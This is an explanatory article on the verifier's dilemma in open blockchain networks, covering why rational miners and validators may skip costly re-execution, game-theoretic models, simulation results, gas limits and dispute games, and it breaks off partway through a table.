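# The verifier's dilemma: why rational parties skip costly verification in open computing networks

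## What does it mean to check a computation in an open network?

The verifier's dilemma is an incentive problem in blockchains and other computing networks that anyone can join. One participant runs a computation and announces the result, and the others should rerun it before they accept the result. Rerunning it takes time and money, and almost always confirms the result, so a participant who cares only about profit may accept results without checking them. One such participant does little harm, but if most do this, a false result can enter the shared record and stay there.

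### Blocks, miners and validators

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, the nodes of the network, hold in identical copies. Entries are added in batches called blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic hash of the block before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes whenever the data does. Nobody can rewrite an old block unnoticed, because its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next block. Bitcoin's ledger mostly records payments. Ethereum, which started in 2015, also stores and runs smart contracts, which are programs whose results the network should enforce. A smart contract might hold the bids in an auction and pass the prize to the highest bidder without an auctioneer.

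Nobody controls who joins an open network. As an article in acmqueue points out, anyone can download the Bitcoin software and connect as many computers as they like without giving a name. One person could therefore pose as ten thousand, which would make a vote by head count worthless. These extra identities, called Sybil identities, are easy to create because a blockchain identity is only a cryptographic key, which a laptop can generate in a fraction of a second. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, by Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, lists this among the difficulties that open networks have and closed ones don't. Open networks also have to work without knowing who or how many the participants are, even as people come and go.

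Bitcoin's answer is proof of work. Participants called miners compete to add the next block by searching for a number that, combined with the block's text, gives a hash in a certain range. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, no known method works better than guessing. A miner's chance of winning therefore depends on how much hardware it runs, and splitting that hardware among a hundred names does not improve the odds. The winner adds its block and collects newly minted coins plus the fees from the transactions inside. Miners then compete to add the block that follows it.

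Ethereum worked the same way until September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake, which uses deposits instead of puzzles. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, a participant becomes a validator by locking up 32 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), and the protocol can destroy some or all of that deposit if the validator breaks certain rules, a penalty called slashing. One participant can still pose as a hundred validators, but must lock up a separate deposit for each.

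### From submission to acceptance

*Gas and fees*, another page of the same documentation, gives an example in which Jordan has to pay Taylor 1 ETH. Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and a plain transfer takes 21,000 units. Jordan pays 12 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), of which 10 are a base fee that the protocol sets and 2 are a tip. Jordan's account therefore goes down by 1.000252 ETH. Taylor receives 1 ETH, the protocol destroys the base fee of 0.00021 ETH, and the validator who puts the payment into a block receives the tip of 0.000042 ETH.

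When Jordan pays Taylor on Ethereum, Jordan's wallet signs a transaction and sends it to a node, which checks the signature and the balance and passes the transaction on. The transaction then waits in a pool. Every 12 seconds the protocol randomly picks one validator to be the proposer, the party who posts a result for others to accept or dispute. The proposer takes transactions from the pool, executes them, and publishes a block along with the resulting changes, including a lower balance for Jordan and a higher one for Taylor. The other nodes should then execute every transaction in the block again and compare their results with the proposer's. A randomly chosen committee of validators votes on the block, and each member should vote for it only if its own results match. The block becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of all deposits have backed the checkpoints that cover it. After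 that, anyone who wanted to undo it would have to give up at least a third of all the ETH on deposit.

A smart-contract call is processed the same way but requires more computation. Suppose Jordan next asks an auction contract to sort its bids and settle, which uses 2.1 million gas, a hundred times as much as the payment. At the same prices, the tip is also a hundred times larger, 0.0042 ETH, and the proposer gets all of it. Every other node must repeat a hundred times as much metered work and receives none of the tip. Jordan must state in advance how much gas the call may use. If the program runs out of gas before it finishes, the protocol undoes its changes but still charges the fee, so an endless loop cannot tie up the network for free.

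Each block also has a gas limit, which caps the work the block can impose on everyone who re-executes it. The limit changes over time. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) postponed an increase to 200 million gas that had been scheduled for 26 October 2026 on Hoodi, a test network.

An optimistic rollup runs computations off the main blockchain and posts the results to it. Each result stands unless someone, called a challenger, disputes it in time. If that happens, a dispute game narrows the disagreement to a single step that the blockchain can check with little computation.

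### Who earns money for checking?

*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that under Ethereum's proof of work at the time, the miner who won the race to produce a block received 2 ETH plus the transaction fees, while the miners who re-executed that block received nothing for it.

Under proof of stake, validators do earn something for voting. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, also from Ethereum's documentation, gives the formula, which divides the standard reward into 64 parts, of which 54 are for timely votes, 8 for proposing blocks and 2 for a side duty. A vote names the newest block and two checkpoints, and it earns its reward if it agrees with the majority. The protocol can't check what the validator's computer did before the vote, so a validator who correctly guesses the majority's verdict earns exactly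 as much as one who executed every transaction.

No penalty applies to skipping re-execution itself. A validator loses part of its deposit for signing two blocks in the same 12-second slot, for voting for two candidates for the same block, or for casting a vote that "surrounds" another and so amounts to rewriting history. A validator that skips re-execution does risk voting for a block that the majority rejects. For a wrong vote on the newest block, it forgoes 14 of the 64 parts but pays no fine. For wrong checkpoints, it pays as much as the right ones would have earned. How much this risk deters a validator depends on the others. If most of them also skip re-execution, its vote matches the majority and earns the full reward.

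### Checking as a game

Game theory studies situations like this, in which the best choice depends on what others do. In game theory, a rational player chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. Suppose two validators, A and B, look at the same posted result, and checking it costs 1 (the numbers here are only illustrative). If at least one of them checks, any error is caught and does no damage. If neither does, there is a one-in-ten chance that a false result is accepted and costs each of them 40, an expected loss of 4 each. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

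| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **A skips** | 0, −1 | −4, −4 |

A's best response to a given choice by B is the action that gives A the highest payoff against it. If B checks, A does better to skip, since 0 beats −1. If B skips, A does better to check, since −1 beats −4. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by switching alone. This game has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that each player settles on one action. Either A checks and B skips, or B checks and A skips. In both, the validator who skips is free-riding, which means benefiting from the other's checking without doing any. The protocol is meant to have both validators check, but that is not an equilibrium, because either one could gain by skipping.

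The equilibrium depends on how much checking costs. If checking cost 5 instead of 1, a verifier would do best to skip it whatever anyone else did, so the only equilibrium would be one in which nobody checks.

The original numbers don't determine which validator checks. Strangers who know each other only as cryptographic keys have no obvious way to agree on this, so they may end up in a mixed equilibrium, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose B checks with probability *q*. Checking reduces A's payoff by 1 for certain, and skipping reduces it by 4(1 − *q*) on average. A is indifferent when 4(1 − *q*) = 1, which gives *q* = 3/4. By symmetry, A also checks with probability 3/4, so one result in sixteen goes through unchecked.

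In this model, adding validators makes it more likely that nobody checks a result. Each of *n* validators skips with probability *s*, where the probability that the other *n* − 1 all skip is *s*ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/4. The chance that nobody checks is then *s*ⁿ = (1/4)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. With ten validators, each checks about one result in seven, and the chance that nobody checks is about 21 percent. This chance approaches 25 percent as the number of validators grows. The model is crude because it fixes the share of false results at one in ten, whereas a dishonest proposer would choose when to lie and would do so more often if nobody seemed to be checking.

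Researchers applied this kind of analysis to blockchains before the verifier's dilemma had a name. In *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, Kroll, Davey and Felten treated mining as a game and looked for its Nash equilibria.

### The dilemma and its name

*Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena, 2015) introduced the term "verifier's dilemma" for a choice that proof-of-work miners face. A miner that stops to check a block that takes real effort to re-execute loses time in the race for the next block. A miner that skips the check may build on a block that the others will reject, and would then lose the reward for its own block. The paper argues that rational miners have good reason to accept blocks they have not validated, which leaves the network open to false results.

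In *How to verify computation with a rational network*, Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) add that the miner can also go back to an earlier block and extend the chain from there with a block that omits the heavy transaction. Which option pays best depends on what the other miners are doing, which the miner cannot observe.

*Professor Prateek Saxena Honoured with ACM CCS Test-of-Time Award* (NUS School of Computing, 2025) describes the 2015 paper as challenging the assumption of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous designer, that honest participants control most of the computing power. Luu and his co-authors assumed that participants are rational instead. According to Truebit, the company that Teutsch founded, the initial reviews included a "strong reject", and the reviewers were persuaded only after the Bitcoin chain split in July 2015. The split also prompted Wilcox (2015) to make much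 the same point in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, a message to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list. He argued that miners have an incentive to skip verification if it uses any resources, and that only the risk of building on a bad block deters them.

### Three reasons to skip

Arguments about the dilemma tend to conflate several motives for skipping verification. Separating them is useful because a remedy for one may not affect the others.

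While a miner re-executes a block to check it, its rivals are already guessing at the next puzzle, so the delay costs the miner money. Faster software or smaller blocks would shorten the delay. Ethereum ended its puzzle race in 2022, but its validators still face a milder time pressure because a vote must be timely to earn its full reward.

Checking is also unpaid, which would matter even if nobody were racing, because computers and electricity cost money. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) argue that paying for checks does not solve this, because a reward of any size gives nobody a reason to check properly. The payer receives a statement that the result is fine, which looks the same whether or not the checker did any work.

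Validators may also skip verification because they expect others to check. This is the free-riding in the payoff table, and it can persist even with a generous fee and unlimited time, because a validator who trusts the others to catch errors can collect the fee and save the effort. The expectation also tends to reinforce itself. Proposers who believe that somebody is checking have little reason to cheat, so the checks find nothing, and each validator has one more reason to stop. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, 2024) uses "verifier's dilemma" specifically for this situation, in which a secure system has so few cheaters that honest checking is no longer profitable.

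## Why can it pay not to check?

According to Luu and colleagues, the dilemma arises because proof of work pays miners nothing for checking. This hardly matters while a block takes a few hundredths of a second to check. But anyone can send the network a transaction that takes much longer, and they described two attacks that use such transactions. One slows down miners who check, and the other gets false results past miners who don't.

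### Two attacks with heavy transactions

In the first attack, someone floods the network with transactions that take a long time to execute, and miners who follow the rules waste computing power re-executing them. Gas fees should make this too expensive. *Research on the Security of Blockchain Data* (2018), a survey, explains that they don't stop an attacker who is also a miner, because the fees in a block go to whoever mined it. An attacker who puts these transactions into its own block pays the fees to itself, so even a very high fee costs it nothing.

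The attacker also gains time, because it already knows what its transactions do and can start on the next block while its rivals are still re-executing the last one. Suppose it has a tenth of the network's computing power, a new block appears every 12 seconds on average, and the heavy block takes a full minute to check. If every rival checks, the attacker's chance of also winning the next block rises from 10 percent to about 45 percent. *Sluggish Mining* (Fiz Pontiveros, Ferreira Torres and State, 2020) studies this as a business strategy, in which a miner deliberately writes contracts that are slow to verify to delay its competitors.

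Ethereum's gas limit gives only partial protection because it caps gas, and Alharby and colleagues found that processor time does not rise in proportion to gas. An attacker can therefore pick operations that take a long time for the gas they use. A later change to the fees gives more protection. Ethereum now destroys the base fee, so block producers get back only the tips on their own transactions. At the prices in Jordan's example, filling a block with 8 million gas of one's own transactions would cost 0.08 ETH.

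The second attack targets a user who pays for a computation. Suppose a contract offers a reward for the product of two large matrices and checks each answer by doing the multiplication itself. A cheat submits a wrong answer. Miners could expose it by re-executing the contract, but that takes a long time, so those who want to start on the next block accept the transaction without checking. The contract pays the cheat, and the user loses the reward without getting a correct product.

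No checking policy protects miners from both attacks. If they check everything, an attacker can slow them down. If they check only light transactions, they leave the heavy ones open to fraud, and people who pay for computation pay mostly for heavy ones. *Research on the Security of Blockchain Data* notes that Bitcoin is less exposed because it accepts only certain standard types of transaction. Jain and colleagues think the dilemma could still affect Bitcoin if its blocks held so many transactions that checking them took real effort. For Ethereum, Luu and his co-authors proposed splitting heavy computations into small transactions spread over several blocks, so that no single check would be worth skipping.

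### The best choice depends on the other miners

The table shows how much a miner's best choice depends on what other miners choose. In this example, miner M has 10 percent of the network's computing power and has just received a block that takes 3.18 seconds to check. Blocks appear every 12 seconds on average. The table gives M's approximate chance of earning the next block reward, leaving out the head start of the miner who made the block M received.

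| | Other miners check | Other miners skip |
|---|---|---|
| **M checks, block is valid** | 10% | 8% |
| **M skips, block is valid** | 12% | 10% |
| **M checks, block is false** | 10% | about 0% |
| **M skips, block is false** | about 0% | 10% |

If the others check the block, they all pause for the same 3.18 seconds. M would not fall behind by checking too, but skipping gives it a head start worth about two percentage points. If the block is false, though, the others reject it and anything M has built on it. On balance, M does better to skip unless at least about one in five such blocks is false.

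If the others skip checking, M falls behind when it checks a valid block. Checking a false one is worse, because M then refuses to build on it and works alone on a branch that the others, who hold 90 percent of the computing power, ignore. So M should skip checking no matter how many blocks are false. The two validators in the previous section each lost money when a false result got through, so each had a reason to check if the other didn't. Here, M cares only about its next reward, and the majority decides which blocks earn one.

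The third option that Jain and colleagues mention is for M to go back to an earlier block and leave out the heavy transaction. This also depends on the majority, because M's new branch starts one block behind and M's block earns a reward only if enough other miners switch to that branch.

M cannot observe which column of the table applies, but skipping is the better choice in both as long as false blocks are rare.

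### How much does a miner gain by skipping?

Alharby and colleagues quantified the argument for Ethereum as it stood in 2020. They measured how long real transactions take to execute and used those times in a simulated network, because an outside observer can't tell a miner who skips verification from one who checks quickly.

The researchers randomly sampled about 324,000 contract transactions from Ethereum's history. Of these, 3,915 created a new contract and the rest called an existing one. They ran each transaction 200 times on a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz Intel i7 processor and averaged the times. They fitted statistical models to the results so that they could generate as many realistic transactions as they needed. They modeled gas use and gas prices with mixtures of bell curves fitted to the logarithms of the data. To predict processor time from gas, they trained a random forest,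 which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On transactions it had not seen, the model explained 93 percent of the variation in processor time for contract calls and 82 percent for contract creation. The price that senders offered per unit of gas was unrelated to how long their transactions took.

Alharby and his co-authors then filled 10,000 simulated blocks at each of five gas limits. The middle column below shows the average time they found for checking one block. The last column applies their formula, explained below, to a miner who has 10 percent of the computing power and is the only one to skip checking, assuming 12.42 seconds between blocks.

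| Gas limit | Seconds to check a block | Extra income from skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.23 | 1.7% |
| 16 million | 0.46 | 3.3% |
| 32 million | 0.87 | 6.3% |
| 64 million | 1.56 | 11% |
| 128 million | 3.18 | 22% |

Ethereum's block gas limit was about 8 million at the time, so skipping verification increased a miner's revenue by less than 2 percent. With a reward of 2 ETH per block, a miner of this size earned about 1,390 ETH a day before fees, and skipping verification would have added about 23 ETH. With a limit of 128 million gas, it would have added more than 300 ETH a day.

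The formula needs three quantities. Let *s* be the combined share of computing power held by miners who skip, *v* the seconds it takes to check a block, and *b* the average seconds between blocks. Checking holds a miner back only to the extent that others keep mining in the meantime, so the effective delay is

*d* = *s* × *v*

If nobody skips, everyone pauses together and *d* is zero. The miners who check would have won a share 1 − *s* of all blocks, and the delay reduces this to

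(1 − *s*) × *b* / (*b* + *d*)

The miners who skip divide the remaining blocks among themselves in proportion to their computing power.

In the paper's example, ten miners each have 10 percent of the mining power, and one of them skips verification. Checking a block takes 3.18 seconds, and the interval between blocks is 12 seconds. The delay is 0.1 × 3.18 = 0.318 seconds. The nine miners who check win 0.9 × 12 / 12.318 = 0.877 of all blocks instead of 0.9. The one who skips wins the other 0.123, which is 23 percent more than its 10 percent share. The paper gives 0.122, which is the result for the 12.42-second interval used in its simulations.

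Rearranging the formula shows that, per unit of computing power, a miner who skips earns (*b* + *v*) / *b* times as much as one who checks, whatever the value of *s*. With these numbers the ratio is 1.265, whether one miner in ten skips or nine in ten. The first miner to skip gains 23 percent. Once nine have skipped, the last one still checking earns 19 percent less than its fair share and can recover the loss only by skipping too. When all ten skip, each earns a tenth of the rewards, as it did when all ten checked. Their only gain is some saved electricity, and blocks are no longer checked.

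Small miners have more to gain from skipping verification than large ones, relative to their size, because a larger share of the blocks they receive comes from other miners. At 128 million gas, the paper reports that skipping verification raises the income of a miner with 40 percent of the computing power by about 14 percent. For a miner with 5 percent of the power, the paper reports a gain of 22 percent in one place and 24 percent in another, and its formula gives 24 percent.

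The simulations modelled ten miners, one of whom skipped verification, in 100 runs of three simulated days each. The results agreed closely with the formula, although it slightly overstated the gain from skipping for the largest blocks. One likely reason is that the miner who made the last block doesn't have to check it either, so the miner who skips isn't the only one who starts early on the next block.

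### What the formula leaves out

Alharby and his co-authors call their estimate a worst case. They assume that every block is full and contains only contract transactions, whereas many real transactions were plain payments that take almost no time to check. They also assume that all blocks are valid, that all miners have identical hardware, and that blocks travel across the network instantly. They took their timings from a single machine running an Ethereum client written in Python, a slow language for this kind of work. A faster client would reduce every figure in the middle column of the table, and therefore the gains from skipping verification.

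A more basic doubt is whether miners need to stop mining while they check. Jain and colleagues point out that miners use specialised hardware for proof of work, while general computations need general-purpose computers. A miner could therefore start mining on top of a new block immediately while checking it on another machine, and drop the block if the check failed. It would lose mining time only if the block was false, and then only the few seconds until the check finished. Checking would still cost something, but far less than the formula implies.

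The model also leaves out a disadvantage of skipping verification. A miner who hasn't executed the last block doesn't know the resulting balances, which makes it hard to fill the next block with transactions that will go through. The miner might have to publish an empty block and give up the fees. In 2020 those fees would have been modest compared with the fixed reward of 2 ETH.

These objections affect how much a miner gains by skipping verification more than whether it gains. If checking takes some time away from mining and invalid blocks are rare, a larger gas limit makes skipping more attractive.

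### Faster checks and planted errors

Alharby and colleagues also simulated two remedies. The first is to check transactions in parallel. Two transactions conflict if one changes data that the other uses, and conflicting transactions have to run one after another. The rest can run side by side on several processors. If a fraction *c* of transactions conflict and the miner has *p* processors, the time to check a block shrinks by the factor

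*c* + (1 − *c*) / *p*

If 40 percent of transactions conflict and the miner has four processors, verification takes 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 times as long as it does on one processor. In the ten-miner example, this cuts the delay from 0.318 to 0.175 seconds, and the miner who skips verification wins 11.3 percent of blocks instead of 12.3 percent.

Each added processor helps less, because conflicting transactions still have to run one after another. At 8 million gas, going from 2 processors to 16 cut the gain from skipping for a miner with 10 percent of the computing power from about 1.2 percent to 0.7 percent. No number of processors can make skipping unprofitable in this model, since checking always takes some time. A network that halves its checking time also loses the benefit if it then doubles its gas limit.

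Parallel checking has practical problems too. The miner who makes a block has to work out which transactions conflict and attach a schedule, which isn't simple, and the other miners have to rely on that schedule being right. Ethereum's software would also need to run several transactions at once, which it couldn't do at the time.

The second remedy is to plant invalid blocks, an idea Alharby and his co-authors adapted from the forced errors of Teutsch and Reitwießner. In the simulation, a special node with 4 percent of the network's computing power produces only invalid blocks. Miners who check blocks discard these, but a miner who skips the check may build on one and lose its own reward.

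When 4 percent of blocks were deliberately invalid, skipping verification was no longer profitable at 8 million gas. A miner with 10 percent of the computing power who skipped earned about 5 percent less than its fair share, whereas without the invalid blocks it would have gained less than 2 percent. At 128 million gas, skipping still paid, although the gain fell from about 22 percent to 13.6 percent. The network would need many more invalid blocks to offset a gain that large.

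Large miners lost a greater share of their income by skipping verification. At 8 million gas, a miner with 5 percent of the computing power lost about 3 percent of its income, while a miner with 40 percent lost about 24 percent. The paper doesn't explain this, but a large miner that has landed on a false branch will quickly add more blocks to it. The honest branch then takes longer to overtake it, so the miner wastes more work before it notices.

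Of the two remedies, only this one can make checking more profitable than skipping, but it uses computing power and makes honest miners check deliberately invalid blocks. Alharby and his co-authors expect that the Ethereum community would be very hesitant to accept this overhead. They tested the remedy in a network where most miners check. If most miners skipped checking, they would build on the invalid blocks, and the errors would become part of the accepted chain.

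### When validators vote instead of race

Bitcoin and Ethereum Classic, the two examples in *Verifier's Dilemma in Proof-of-Work Public Blockchains*, still use mining races. Ethereum and many newer networks have validators who vote instead. Alharby and his co-authors suspected that this might make the dilemma worse. Without mining puzzles, checking would be a larger share of a validator's work, and a validator who checked too slowly could miss the time window for its own block.

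Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2019), in *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains*, studied the case where time doesn't matter. They modelled a committee of *n* members that decides on one block at a time, as in voting protocols such as Tendermint and HotStuff. In each round one member proposes a block, and every member chooses whether to check it and whether to vote for it. The committee accepts the block if it gets at least ν (nu) votes. Otherwise the next member on the list proposes a block.

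Most members are rational, but *f* of them are Byzantine, the standard term for participants who may break the rules in any way. In this model they want to do as much damage as possible, so they propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid ones. A member who votes for a block that the committee accepts earns a reward, but checking and voting both cost something. If the committee accepts an invalid block, every rational member, including those who checked it and voted against it, loses more than the reward is worth.

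The results depend on whether a member's own choice can change the outcome. To see this, take a committee of ten with two Byzantine members. Suppose that the reward is 10, checking costs 2, voting costs 1, and an invalid block costs each rational member 50. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Suppose first that two votes are enough to accept a block. The two Byzantine members can then pass an invalid block by themselves, and the rational members can pass a valid one even if one of them doesn't vote, so no single rational member can change the result. The proposer is Byzantine one time in five, so a rational member who votes without checking expects 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −1. One who checks first and votes only for valid blocks expects −4.8, and one who never votes expects −10. They therefore all vote without checking, even though invalid blocks make them lose money on average.

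If a block instead needs seven votes, the Byzantine members can no longer pass one alone, but Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues prove that this rule allows more than one equilibrium. In one of them, no rational member checks or votes, and the committee never accepts a block. A member who voted alone would spend effort on voting and gain nothing, because one extra vote would not bring the total to seven. Yet the eight rational members, out of ten in total, would all be better off if they all voted.

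In the other equilibrium, the one a designer would want, members' fixed positions on a list determine who checks. The first six check and vote only for valid blocks, and the last four vote without checking. An invalid block can then get at most six votes, two from the Byzantine members and four from the blind voters, which is one too few to pass. If a single checker started voting blindly, an invalid block could pass, so each checker has a reason to keep checking. The two validators in the previous section had no such way to settle who would check.

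A checker expects to check 1.2 blocks before the committee accepts one, because one time in five the first proposer is Byzantine and the committee needs another round. After fees and costs, the checker is left with 6.6 and a blind voter with about 8.8. Even so, a checker would lose by joining the blind voters if an invalid block does enough harm. Skipping one check saves 2, and it lets an invalid block through only if the proposer, who is first on the list, is Byzantine and the other Byzantine member is also among the first six. If the other were among the last four, there would be fewer rational blind voters to add to the Byzantine votes. The proposer has a 1/5 chance of being Byzantine. The other Byzantine member is then equally likely to be in any of the nine remaining positions, five of which are among the first six. The combined chance is 1/5 × 5/9 = 1/9, so checking is worthwhile only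 if the harm from an invalid block exceeds roughly 2 × 9 = 18, as it does at 50 but would not at 15.

The same condition is much harder to meet in a larger committee, even with the same proportions as the committee of ten, because any one member's check almost never affects the outcome. With 100 members, 20 of them Byzantine, and 70 votes needed, the members in the first 51 positions check. One checker's lapse lets an invalid block through only if the first proposer is Byzantine and all 20 Byzantine members are among those 51, which has a chance of about one in 18 million. For the checkers to keep checking, an invalid block would have to cost each of them more than 15 million times as much as a check.

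The model is fragile in other ways. It assumes that members know exactly how many of their colleagues are Byzantine and that no message is ever lost. Even in the good equilibrium, one careless checker can be enough to let an invalid block pass. Having more members check would leave room for error, but then no single check would be decisive and each checker would again do better to skip. Amoussou-Guenou and his co-authors also leave out slashing. A fine for voting for an invalid block could give members a reason to check even when their vote isn't decisive, provided somebody else discovers the block is invalid.

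## How does this limit what smart contracts can enforce?

Everyone in a network can agree on a wrong result. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with the Byzantine generals, a puzzle in which several generals exchange messages to agree on whether to attack or retreat. Neither plan is true or false, so the generals succeed if they all choose the same one. The product of two matrices, however, has a correct answer regardless of what people agree on. If every miner accepts a wrong product without checking it, all copies of the ledger still match, and the contract pays whoever cheated.

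No court enforces a smart contract, so it can reliably enforce only what the participants check. Teutsch and Reitwießner compare the capacity of the whole Ethereum network to that of a smartphone, because every node repeats the same work. Faster computers would raise that capacity, but they consider the verifier's dilemma the real bottleneck. Rational miners stop checking when a block takes more than a certain amount of work to verify, so contracts that need more than that may not execute correctly.

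### How much will miners check for free?

Luu and colleagues modeled where that point lies. They call a blockchain that runs programs a "consensus computer" and assume that its miners are ε-rational. An ε-rational miner checks honestly and without pay if skipping the check would save it no more than a small fraction ε (epsilon) of the work of mining a block, and skips the check otherwise. When all miners behave this way, the network gives correct answers for any computation whose check stays within that limit.

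The formula of Alharby and colleagues can translate this into seconds. It puts the gain from skipping at *v* / *b*, the time to check a block divided by the time between blocks, so miners keep checking as long as

*v* ≤ ε × *b*

If ε is 2 percent and blocks are 12.42 seconds apart, a block may take up to 0.25 seconds to check. Based on the 2020 timings, a block of 8 million gas would take 0.23 seconds, which is within this limit, but a block of 16 million gas would exceed it.

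A miner who cared only about profit would have an ε of zero. ε represents whatever keeps real miners honest when little money is at stake, such as the trouble of modifying their software. Its value is a guess about how people behave, and the protocol doesn't determine it. Jain and his co-authors also rely on ε, though they only require a majority of miners to be ε-rational.

A contract has to split larger computations into pieces small enough for miners to be willing to check. Suppose it must check the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. The product has a million entries, and each takes 1,000 multiplications, so a full check takes a billion. If miners are willing to check a million multiplications per block, the contract can check 1,000 entries per block and finish after 1,000 blocks, or 3 hours and 20 minutes at 12 seconds per block. The user still pays fees for all one billion multiplications.

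Luu and his co-authors also proposed checking only a random sample. If a cheat got 1 percent of the entries wrong, a randomly chosen entry would be correct with probability 0.99, so the chance that 459 of them were all correct would be 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1 percent. Checking 459 entries takes fewer than half a million multiplications, which fits into a single block. The contract has to choose the entries after the cheat has posted the answer, or the cheat would make sure those entries were right. Even then, a sample can only show that an answer is mostly correct. If one entry in the million is wrong, 459 checks will find it less than once in 2,000 attempts. Sampling is therefore no use for a ledger, where the one wrong entry could be somebody's balance.

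Heavy contracts also have trouble getting into a block in the first place, because the miner who includes a contract should execute it first. Bahrani, Christ and colleagues (2020), in *Large Ethereum Contracts and Gas Fee Non-linearity*, calculated what fee would make this worthwhile under proof of work. Their miner cares only about the next block and can't mine while it is executing the contract. If a rival publishes a block in the meantime, the miner has to start over, because the new block may have changed the data that the contract uses. For a miner with a share α (alpha) of the computing power whose rivals all ignore the contract, the fee must be at least

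e^((1 − α)*t*) − 1

times the block reward. Here *t* is the time to execute the contract, measured in average block intervals, and e is about 2.718. A miner with 10 percent of the computing power needs 9 percent of a block reward for a contract that takes a tenth of an interval. For a contract that takes three intervals, it needs almost 14 block rewards. The contract runs 30 times as long, but the fee has to be about 150 times as high.

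At a fixed gas price, a contract's fee rises only in proportion to the gas it uses. Miners would therefore leave out the contracts that take the most computation, or include them without running them if the fee was high and the result looked plausible. Bahrani and colleagues thought these effects hardly mattered in 2020, because the gas limit kept the work of executing contracts small compared with the work of mining.

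### The gas limit as a cap

Ethereum's gas limit serves a similar purpose to ε by capping the work in each block. The cap is low by the standards of ordinary computing. An addition uses 3 gas, so a program that does a billion additions uses at least 3 billion. At the current limit of 60 million gas per block, it would fill 50 blocks and occupy the entire network for ten minutes, while a laptop can do the same additions in about a second. At the 12 gwei per unit of gas that Jordan paid, the program would cost 36 ETH. Since December 2025, Ethereum has also capped each transaction at about 16.8 million gas, so the user would have to split the program into at least 179 transactions.

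Validators set the block limit. Each proposer can raise or lower it by about 0.1 percent, so it drifts toward the value most of them have chosen, usually the default in their software. In 2024 it was 30 million, the same as in 2021, and a speaker on the Bankless podcast *Ethereum Beast Mode* said the main chain had "remained stagnant" over those years. *Checkpoint #5* (Nixo, 2025) reported that the limit had reached 45 million in July 2025, after testing teams found that level safe. According to *Checkpoint #7* (Ethereum Foundation, 2025), all the main client programs would default to 60 million by the upgrade of 3 December 2025.

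*Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026) reports that developers meeting in Svalbard agreed on a much larger increase, to at least 200 million gas, after the next upgrade, Glamsterdam. That upgrade has run into delays, including the postponed test on Hoodi, and the limit was still 60 million in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories*.

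Raising the limit from 60 to 200 million more than triples the work that a validator can avoid by skipping verification, unless checking gets faster too. Glamsterdam should help by including with each block a list of the data its transactions use, so nodes can tell which transactions conflict and run the rest in parallel. Parallel checking lacked this kind of schedule when Alharby and colleagues simulated it. *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* describes a longer-term plan in which validators check a short validity proof instead of re-executing the block.

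### When gas mismeasures work

A cap on gas limits the work in a block only if gas measures work accurately. The Ethereum Foundation's *Repricings for block proving* describes gas as a single stand-in for computation, bandwidth, disk access and the growth of stored data. Developers assign each operation a price in gas and sometimes set it too low.

In September 2016 attackers exploited an operation that looks up the size of another contract's code. The operation cost only 20 gas but often made a node read from its disk, which is slow. The attackers' transactions called it about 50,000 times per block, for a total of 1 million gas, and some blocks took tens of seconds to process. The network slowed down badly, though its nodes continued to agree with each other. In October the developers raised the price to 700 gas, so 50,000 calls would cost 35 million gas, far more than a block could hold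 at the time.

Teutsch and Reitwießner consider these attacks related to the verifier's dilemma. Slow blocks like the attackers' make skipping verification more profitable, although the attackers did not get a false result accepted.

The repricing fixed one operation, but the problem was more general. In *Broken Metre* (2020), Perez and Livshits replayed real Ethereum transactions and found very little correlation between the gas each one used and the processor time or memory it took. Gas mostly reflected how much data a transaction stored. Perez and Livshits then used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates, to find contracts that ran as slowly as possible for their gas. These contracts ran more than a hundred times slower than typical ones.

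This seems to conflict with Alharby and colleagues' model, which predicted processor time from gas quite accurately. But they sampled transactions from ordinary users, and a flexible statistical model can predict processor time well for those even when its relationship to gas is not simple. Perez and Livshits looked for the worst case, which is what matters when an attacker chooses the transaction.

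Developers are still correcting the prices. The plan for 200 million gas comes with two proposals that change the cost of creating and reading stored data. EconoTimes reports that auditors found about 200 types of contract that these changes could affect, mainly by making them more expensive to use. Each correction could also break any existing contract that depends on the old prices.

Gas also can't cover work on transactions that never enter a block. A proposer may have to execute a transaction to find out whether the transaction can be included, and if it can't, nobody pays the proposer for that work.

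### Settling a dispute in thirty rounds

A different approach is to run heavy computations off the blockchain and use the blockchain only to settle disagreements about them. The idea comes from refereed delegation of computation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed for cloud computing. A user with a weak computer sends the same program to several cloud services, at least one of which is assumed to be honest. If the answers agree, the user accepts them. If two services disagree, the user acts as a referee, finding the first step at which their computations differ and running only that step to see which service is wrong.

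Teutsch and Reitwießner's verification game for Truebit uses the same method, with the blockchain as referee. The proposer and the challenger both run the program on their own computers and track its state, which is the contents of its memory and its current position in the code. Anyone who runs the program correctly gets the same state after the same number of steps, so the proposer can post a hash of the state at a given step and the challenger can compare it with the hash of its own state.

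Suppose the program takes 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) steps, and the proposer's computation goes wrong at step 700,000,000. In each round, the parties compare their states at the midpoint of the disputed range. If the states match, the error came later; otherwise, it happened at or before that step.

| Round | Step compared | Same state? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
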